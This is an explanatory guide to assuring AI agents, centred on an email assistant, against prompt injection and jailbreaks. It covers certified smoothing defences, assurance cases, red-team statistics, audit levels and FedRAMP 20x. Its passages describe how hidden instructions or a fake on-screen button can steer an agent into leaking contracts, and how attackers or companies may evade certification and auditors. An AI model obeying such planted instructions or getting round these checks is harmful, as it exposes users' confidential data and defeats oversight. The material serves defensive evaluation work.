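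Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. A policy can allow or block an action called "send email", but the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write long plans with branches for whatever might appear. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers couldn't add steps to the plan, but a fake button could steer an agent into an existing branch and from there to a malicious website.

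### Randomised smoothing, a guarantee about the model itself

Researchers have also tried to prove properties of the model instead of the software around it. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for image classifiers in 2019. An attacker can sometimes make a classifier misread a stop sign by changing the image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and gives the most common answer.

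If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the classifier gives the same answer for a share $p$ of all noisy copies, then no change to the image smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the most common answer. $R$ is a distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The formula comes from the worst case. A change of size $d$ can lower the share from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma)$ at most, and this stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $R$.

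With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.326 and the radius is about 1.16. The tester has to estimate $p$ by sampling, so the guarantee is statistical. If 299 noisy copies all get the same answer, the tester can be 95% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99. A million identical answers would raise the radius only to about 2.3 at the same confidence.

These radii are small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If each runs from 0 to 1, an attacker who changes them all equally can change each by only 0.003 before leaving the guaranteed region. The guarantee therefore excludes some changes too faint to see, such as brightening the whole image by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which changes each number by about 0.004.

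Text has no such scale. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that a language model works with separate tokens, so it makes no sense to add normally distributed noise to them. A researcher can add noise to the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, but then the radius covers small shifts in those numbers. An attacker who rewords his email replaces most of the tokens and changes the length, which puts the email far outside any small radius even if its meaning stays the same. A one-letter change can also reverse the meaning, as when "do not send" becomes "do now send".

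SmoothLLM, the first defence with a formal certificate against jailbreaks, changes random characters in copies of the prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because attack success rates fall gradually as more characters change. It instead assumes that an attack fails with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, and estimates that probability from two known kinds of attack. This is more realistic, but an attacker can use another kind, such as a persuasive request in plain English, which may well still work after a few characters change, as it would on a human reader. The changes could also introduce errors into ordinary prompts, for example by turning one invoice number into another.

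In 2026, certified defences for language models are still a research subject. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences in general and reports that its own method also works against adaptive attacks. A buyer of a "guaranteed" defence should ask which changes to the text the guarantee covers and what it assumes about attackers. No published certificate covers every way of rewording an email, but a mail server configured to block sending works regardless of the wording.

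### What still has to be tested

A proof that software enforces a policy doesn't show that the policy is right. If the policy lets any employee's request send any file to any supplier, software that enforces it perfectly will still let a contract go to the wrong supplier. For each action the policy allows, the tester should ask what an attacker could do with it, both alone and combined with other allowed actions.

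The tags can be wrong from the start. CaMeL treats the employee's request as trusted, so if he pastes a stranger's text into it, the stranger's instructions become trusted too. Narisetty and colleagues think real systems will fail when tags are first assigned, and note that FIDES, a similar design from Microsoft, treats untagged data as trusted. A tester can send the email assistant text by every route, including attachments, forwarded mail and shared files, and check the tag it gets each time.

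The code may also fail to enforce the policy. In 1972 James Anderson set out three requirements for software that controls access, which he called a reference monitor. It must check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. The first requirement is the easiest to break by accident, for example if a programmer adds a calendar feature that sends invitations without the policy check. The tester can look for such gaps by feeding the worst possible model outputs directly into the software. If the set of actions is fixed, he can try every one, though he could never try every possible email.

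If the policy depends on a language model, part of the security must again be measured as a success rate under adaptive attacks. DRIFT, one of the defences that Ma and colleagues tested, uses a model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, fixed attacks on DRIFT succeeded 2.6% of the time and adaptive attacks 6.4%. Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent, in which a model writes the rules and ordinary code enforces them. On a small open model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to mislead the rule-writing model did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time, though they concede that it may have been weak. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

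Many designs require a person to approve actions that the policy can't settle. Narisetty and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them, though they give no measurements. In the AgentDyn tests, agents stopped for confirmation so often that the researchers had to instruct them not to ask.

To measure how often employees approve harmful requests, the buyer can have a tester mix such requests with ordinary ones over several weeks, using dummy files and an address the tester controls. Ordinary software should write the text on the approval screen, with the real recipient and file name, because a hijacked model could describe a contract as an invoice. If employees approve one harmful request in ten, an attacker who can trigger ten requests has a 65% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the decisions are independent and nobody raises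 the alarm after the first refusal. The assistant should therefore block further requests from the same email once an employee has refused one.

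## Combining the evidence and deciding whether to rely on the system

The buyer of the email assistant may have a clean test report, an auditor's report on the vendor and a copy of the mail server's settings. These support different claims, and none is enough on its own to decide whether to install the assistant. An assurance case combines them in a structured argument that links a security claim to its supporting evidence and the assumptions it needs. Engineers call an assurance case about accidents a safety case.

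### Building the case

The buyer starts from the decision he has to make. Suppose, as before, that a leaked contract would cost the company $200,000, and that doing without the assistant would cost it $10,000 a year. The assistant is then worth having if it leaks fewer than 10,000/200,000 = 0.05 contracts a year on average, or one in 20 years. This gives the top claim:

> While the company uses release 4.2 with the listed settings, hostile emails cause the system to leak contracts less than 0.05 times a year on average.

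He splits the main claim into sub-claims that are narrow enough to check and that together imply it. For each sub-claim, he writes down the evidence, the assumptions the evidence depends on, and an observation that would make him abandon the sub-claim. The figures are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3,650 ordinary hostile emails and one thief who targets the company arrive each year | A hand check of a random sample of mail | Next year resembles last year | A month with several times as many |
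| If the assistant could write to anyone, at most 1 in 1,000 ordinary hostile emails would get a contract out | 2,995 clean trials, and a positive control that did leak | The test emails resemble real ones | Two successes in the next 100 attacks |
| If it could write to anyone, at most 1 in 20 targeted campaigns would succeed | 59 failed campaigns by skilled testers | The testers are as good as the thief | Two successes in the next five campaigns |
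| The assistant can write only to approved addresses | The server's settings, and attempts to send mail elsewhere | There is no other way out, such as a calendar invitation | One message that reaches any other address |
| At most 1 in 100 ordinary attackers and 1 in 5 targeted thieves can read mail at an approved address | Suppliers' reports of hacked accounts | Suppliers notice break-ins and report them | Several hacked supplier accounts in one month |
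| The system stays as it was in the test | An audit of how the vendor controls changes, and hardware attestation | The fingerprint covers every setting that matters | A fingerprint that doesn't match |

The last column comes from eliminative argumentation, a method of gaining confidence in each claim in a case by listing the reasons to doubt it and then removing them. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses the usual name for such a reason, a "defeater". One defeater for the clean trials is that the test emails never arrived, and the positive control removes it. Another is that the vendor trained the assistant on the same emails, which the tester can rule out by writing new ones after the vendor has frozen the system. Any defeater that the buyer can't remove should stay in the case, where the person who approves the purchase can see it.

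The buyer should also check how much doubt has built up across the whole argument. If the top claim needs every sub-claim to be true, and $d_i$ is the doubt about sub-claim $i$, then

$$P(\text{all sub-claims true})\geq 1-\sum_i d_i$$

With 5% doubt about each of six sub-claims, the buyer can be sure of only 70% confidence in the whole, because the doubts could add up to 30%. If the doubts are independent, the figure is 74%. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* gives different rules for combining confidence, depending on how independent and how diverse the sub-claims are. To reach 95% overall when the doubts are added, the buyer would need to hold the doubt about each sub-claim to 0.83%. For the ordinary hostile emails, that means about 4,800 clean trials instead of 2,995. Running more trials is relatively easy, but nobody can be as certain about which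 suppliers' accounts thieves will hack.

### A published case that turns testing hours into risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a full case for an imaginary developer. Its AI assistant could help an amateur with less than $30,000 to cause large-scale harm, and the developer wants to show that its safeguards keep this risk below a threshold. The argument runs as follows:

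1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need to ask.
2. Paid testers try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how long each tester takes. The system doesn't ban the testers' accounts. Instead, the developer adds to their time whatever a banned user would need to get a new account, which a separate team measures.
3. The developer turns the results into a curve, $E(r)$, the extra time that the safeguards cost someone who wants $r$ answers.
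4. Experts estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed after a given time if the assistant has no safeguards. The safeguards then delay each point on that curve. If a person makes $Q$ requests a day,

$$p_{\text{with safeguards}}\big(r/Q+E(r)\big)=p_{\text{without}}(r/Q)$$

For example, if an attacker takes 20 days to make 200 requests, which give him a 5% chance of success, and the safeguards add 30 days, he reaches that 5% chance only after 50 days.

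5. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year, $a$, the damage from a successful one, $D$, and how long people are willing to keep trying, as a probability density $f(t)$. The yearly risk is

$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

The developer calculates this for a world with the protected assistant and for one without the assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

The testers keep working after release because the wider public may find and share jailbreaks. If the forecast risk rises towards the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. To check that a month is enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold.

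This procedure helps interpret the hours that red teams report. An extra 30 days of work matters a great deal if most amateurs give up after three weeks, but very little if they would spend a year. The weakest assumption is that the experts' estimates err on the safe side. The case supports this only with "expert assessment", and red teaming can't check it. If there are ten times as many attempts as the experts think, the risk is ten times as high, but the testers' results would be the same. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative.

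They also assume that causing harm takes at least two weeks, which makes a one-month response useful. Someone stealing a contract through the email assistant has it within seconds. The case for the email assistant therefore has to rest on how often attacks succeed and what a hijacked assistant can do, not on how quickly the vendor reacts.

### The decision about the email assistant

Suppose the company receives 10,000 outside messages a day and one in 1,000 carries an attack, which makes 3,650 attacks a year. After 520 clean trials, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is 0.57%, so up to about 21 attacks a year could still succeed. After 2,995 clean trials, the limit is 0.1%, or about 4 a year. At $200,000 for each contract, the possible losses in both cases far exceed the $10,000 a year the product is worth, so neither result justifies using it.

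Both figures depend on the assumption that the test attacks resemble real ones. If one real attack in 20 used a technique missing from the test, and that technique worked half the time, about 91 attacks a year would succeed, no matter how many clean trials the tester had run. The buyer can compare the test emails with hostile emails that the company's filters have caught, but this leaves out the ones that got past the filters. The 2,995 test emails also have to be unrelated. If the tester wrote them in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, the tester would need about 10,200 emails for the same limit.

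Now the company adds a design limit so that the assistant can send mail only to approved addresses. An attacker then gets the contract only if he can read mail at one of them. If 1 in 100 attackers can, the number of attacks that could succeed falls from 3,650 to 36.5 a year.

| Evidence | Attacks a year that could reach a thief | Upper limit on success rate | Upper limit on leaks a year | Cost of those leaks |
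|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 clean trials | 3,650 | 0.57% | 21 | $4.2 million |
| 2,995 clean trials | 3,650 | 0.1% | 4 | $730,000 |
| 520 clean trials and the address limit | 36.5 | 0.57% | 0.21 | $42,000 |
| 2,995 clean trials and the address limit | 36.5 | 0.1% | 0.037 | $7,300 |

The design limit helps more than the extra trials do. It also helps against the technique that nobody tested, cutting those leaks from 91 a year to about one. The tester has to switch the limit off during the trials, or every attack will fail at the mail server and the test will give no information about the model. He should also send some of the attacks from approved accounts, in case those succeed more often.

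A cap on the number of outgoing messages would be much weaker than a limit on addresses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* models an assistant that may send one message, and shows that hidden instructions can use up that message before the assistant answers the user. One-time permission to use the sending tool fails in the same way. Requiring approval of the exact message, including its recipient and text, prevents this attack in the model.

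The buyer then adds the vendor's SOC 2 Type II report, which covers changes to the assistant and to its list of approved addresses. The report supports the sub-claim that the system stays as it was when tested, but it doesn't change any number in the table. Without that sub-claim, the calculation would apply only to the day of the test.

The thief who targets this company needs a separate line, because he practises first and then sends up to 200 emails. After 59 failed campaigns, the limit on his success rate is 5%. If one such thief comes along each year, with a 1 in 5 chance of being able to read mail at an approved address, the total is

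$$3{,}650\times 0.001\times 0.01+1\times 0.05\times 0.2\approx 0.047$$

leaks a year. This is just below 0.05, so the buyer can install the assistant, as long as he accepts the assumptions in the table. If the list of approved addresses grows until 2 in 100 attackers can read one, the total rises to 0.083 and the case fails.

This calculation is cautious because it uses upper limits. If it instead uses the average rates from two standard starting assumptions, the 520 trials and the address limit together give an estimate of 0.035 to 0.07 leaks a year from ordinary attacks. That range includes the break-even point, so with the shorter test the decision depends on the starting assumption. With 2,995 trials, the range is 0.006 to 0.012, which is below the break-even point.

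### Counting one test twice

A vendor may present a clean test report and a certificate as two pieces of evidence when the certifier relied on that same report. For two results together, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{clean test}\mid\text{insecure})}{P(\text{clean test}\mid\text{secure})}\times\frac{P(\text{certificate}\mid\text{clean test, insecure})}{P(\text{certificate}\mid\text{clean test, secure})}$$

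Suppose 40% of assistants are insecure, and an attack campaign is one-ninth as likely to fail against an insecure assistant as against a secure one, a likelihood ratio of 1/9. After a failed campaign, the buyer's estimate that this assistant is insecure falls from 40% to 7%. If he then counts the certificate as another 1/9, it falls to 0.8%. But if the certifier gives a certificate to every vendor with a clean report, the certificate's ratio is 1, and the estimate should stay at 7%. The certificate may help a buyer who suspects that the vendor forged the report, provided the certifier checked that it was genuine.

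Two separate tests can also overlap. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, compare an argument that supports one claim in several ways to a system that runs several versions of the same program. Such versions tend to fail on the same inputs, and two teams of testers with the same training may likewise overlook the same attacks. Suppose a second team would break only 30% of the insecure assistants that survived the first team, and 5% of the secure ones. A clean result from that team then cuts the odds that the assistant is insecure by a factor of 1.4, rather than by 9 again.

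The buyer can reduce the overlap by choosing evidence of different kinds. The address limit and the attack test are a good pair, because an email that defeats the model has no effect on the mail server. To find hidden overlap, he can ask for the date, testers' names and report number behind each certificate.

### Who should test, and with what access

The vendor's own staff know the system best and can test every release, but they work for a company that wants to sell it. Outsiders have less to gain from a favorable result, but may lack important data. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose that outside assessors examine both how a company built its system and how well the system works. They tried this on a private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing allocation tool, and report that it revealed problems specific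 to each. They don't claim to show that a good process causes good results, so an assessor has to examine both the process and the results.

For the email assistant, the vendor's staff could run automated attacks on every release, while an outside team runs the campaigns the buyer relies on. The outside team needs a working copy, a description of the defences, the logs and the ability to switch off each filter. In the case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer pays testers large sums for successful attacks and ensures they own no shares in the company. Apart from routine repairs, it also avoids training the safeguards on the testers' attacks, because the system might otherwise become good at resisting those testers in particular.

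How far to trust an outside assessment depends on what the assessors could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models.

| Level | Length and cost | What it adds | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Attacks on one system with its filters on and off; some internal documents and interviews | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
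| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Repeats of some of the company's own tests; wider interviews; a check that the audited model is the one in use | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, training data and decisions; continuous monitoring | Deception by several parties together, or through the monitoring system itself |
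| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware attestation, unannounced inspections and several independent teams, all designed to catch a company that is trying to deceive them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At Level 1, auditors mostly accept the company's statements without checking them. At Level 2, they rely mainly on what they have checked themselves. They assume a skilled and determined cheat only at Level 4. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for all developers of advanced models and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they thought that Level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and Level 4 by late 2027, if investment began soon.

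No company will spend $300,000 to check an assistant that is worth $10,000 a year to it. But if 1,000 customers use the same assistant, the vendor can commission one audit for $300 to $600 per customer. The audit can cover the model and the standard software, although each customer still has to check its own permissions and approved addresses.

Vendors also worry about confidentiality, because an auditor with access to a model's weights could leak them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on secured devices, under contracts with penalties. Technical protections are at an early stage. OpenMined, working with Anthropic and UK AISI, has tried software that hides each side's secrets from the other, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues also say that auditors should draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access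 without a good reason.

The supply of auditors may be the hardest problem. Few people have the skills, and many of them own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly and let other specialists take part if they disclose theirs. They also want auditors to be paid in ways that don't make them dependent on the companies they audit. Some of the paper's contributors work for AIUC, which sells certification, so they have an interest in more auditing. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that there are too few auditors, and too little time, to review AI agents one by one. They propose software that converts evidence from many tools into passes and failures and adds these up. That works for checking whether a filter is on, but it would hide the difference between an assistant that fails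 once in 100 attacks and one that fails once in 10,000.

### When the evidence expires

Because AI systems change so often, Brundage and colleagues want each certification to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. They admit that there is no agreement yet on which changes are large enough to count. A buyer can settle this for their own purchase by listing the triggering changes in the contract.

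| Trigger | What no longer holds | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Both measured success rates | Repeat the whole attack test |
| New standing instructions or settings | The same, unless the change is trivial | Rerun the fixed list of attacks, then fresh trials |
| New tool | The claim that mail to approved addresses is the only way out | Inspect the tool's permissions and try to send a dummy file out through it |
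| New data source | The assumption about where hostile text can enter | Plant hostile text in the source |
| New attack method | The assumption that test attacks resemble real ones | Run the new attack, adapted to this assistant |
| A leak or a near miss | The sub-claim that it contradicts | Find the cause, repair it and repeat the campaigns |

Testing starts over with each new model, because 2,995 clean trials of the old model don't limit how often the new one fails. Repeating the automated trials takes about 15 minutes on 100 copies, but the 59 campaigns take 472 hours of skilled work, so a vendor that changes its model every month would need about three full-time testers. The address limit still applies when the model changes, which is another reason to base as much of the case as possible on the design.

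Monitoring the assistant in use has a great advantage over any test because the attacks are real. If the company receives 3,650 attacks in a year and none succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of those attacks is 0.08%. But this limit holds only if the company knows how many attacks there were and notices every leak. If it notices only half of the leaks, the limit doubles. If nobody attacked, a year without leaks is no evidence that the assistant is secure. The dummy contracts with unique reference numbers can help the company notice leaks in daily use too.

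A short period without leaks is weak evidence that the system is secure. If the true rate were 4 leaks a year, a month would pass without one 72% of the time. An attacker may also wait. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) analyses a tester who issues a certificate after enough clean results, and includes a result for adversaries who change their behaviour once they learn that the certificate has been issued. An email thief can similarly save his best attack until the company relies on the assistant. Monitoring may then detect the theft and limit the next one, but it won't undo the loss of the contract.

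### FedRAMP 20x replaces narratives with automatic checks

The US government has begun to demand continuously updated evidence from companies that sell it cloud services. These companies need approval from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). Under its older process, Rev5, a provider had to describe its security controls in packages of hundreds or thousands of pages, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026). The newer process, 20x, instead uses "key security indicators", such as that each user or device can access only the resources it needs. FedRAMP's *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) argued that software could continuously do most of the assessment of a simple cloud service if providers no longer had to write a narrative for every control.

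A provider has to supply evidence both that a measure exists and that it works. In an example from FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), the provider first shows that its firewall has rules to block traffic, and then that the firewall is actually blocking it. An independent assessor examines the measures at least once a year for most classes of certification, and must do more than review documents or screenshots. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires providers to check the state of their machines between assessments, at least every seven days for Class B certifications and every three days for Class C. An out-of-date description of a control counts as a vulnerability that the provider has to fix.

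FedRAMP's consolidated rules have applied to new 20x certifications since 4 July 2026, and FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP's security director, Nicole Thompson, said in May that many agency officials didn't yet know how to evaluate a 20x package. Three AI services have been certified only through 20x, so an agency that wants one of them has no Rev5 package to review instead.

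For an email assistant, 20x would be good evidence that the address limit is still in place this week, but weak evidence about the model. The indicators in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) for access, logging, suppliers and changes to the service don't mention hostile text that a language model might obey. The rules on vulnerabilities list penetration tests and rewards for outside researchers as suitable techniques, but the provider chooses which to use. A vendor could use the same automation to run a list of attacks against the assistant every night and publish the success rate. This would reveal a sudden change in the model, but not a new kind of attack.

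### Questions to put to a vendor

| Question | An adequate answer | An inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly do you claim? | "At most 1 in 20 attackers with eight hours and 200 emails gets a contract out of release 4.2." | "The assistant is protected against prompt injection." |
| Who attacked it, and with what access? | "An outside team with its own copy and a description of our defences ran 59 campaigns. Here is the full report." | "We red-team regularly." |
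| How do you know that the test could have found a weakness? | "The same team broke a deliberately weakened copy in nine campaigns out of ten." | "No attack succeeded." |
| What can the assistant do once someone has hijacked it? | "It can write only to addresses you approve. The mail server enforces this, and you can inspect the settings." | "The model refuses harmful instructions." |
| What does your certificate rest on? | "The auditor checked our change records. For attacks, he relied on the report you already have." | "We hold three certificates." |
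| What happens when something changes? | "We tell you before we change the model, instructions, tools or data sources, and we send you the new test results." | "The certificate is valid until next year." |
| What has monitoring found? | "We detected 40 attacks last year, one of which succeeded. In drills, we noticed eight planted leaks out of ten." | "We have never had an incident." |
| What would make you withdraw the claim? | "Two successes in the next five campaigns. We would tell customers within a day." | "That won't happen." |
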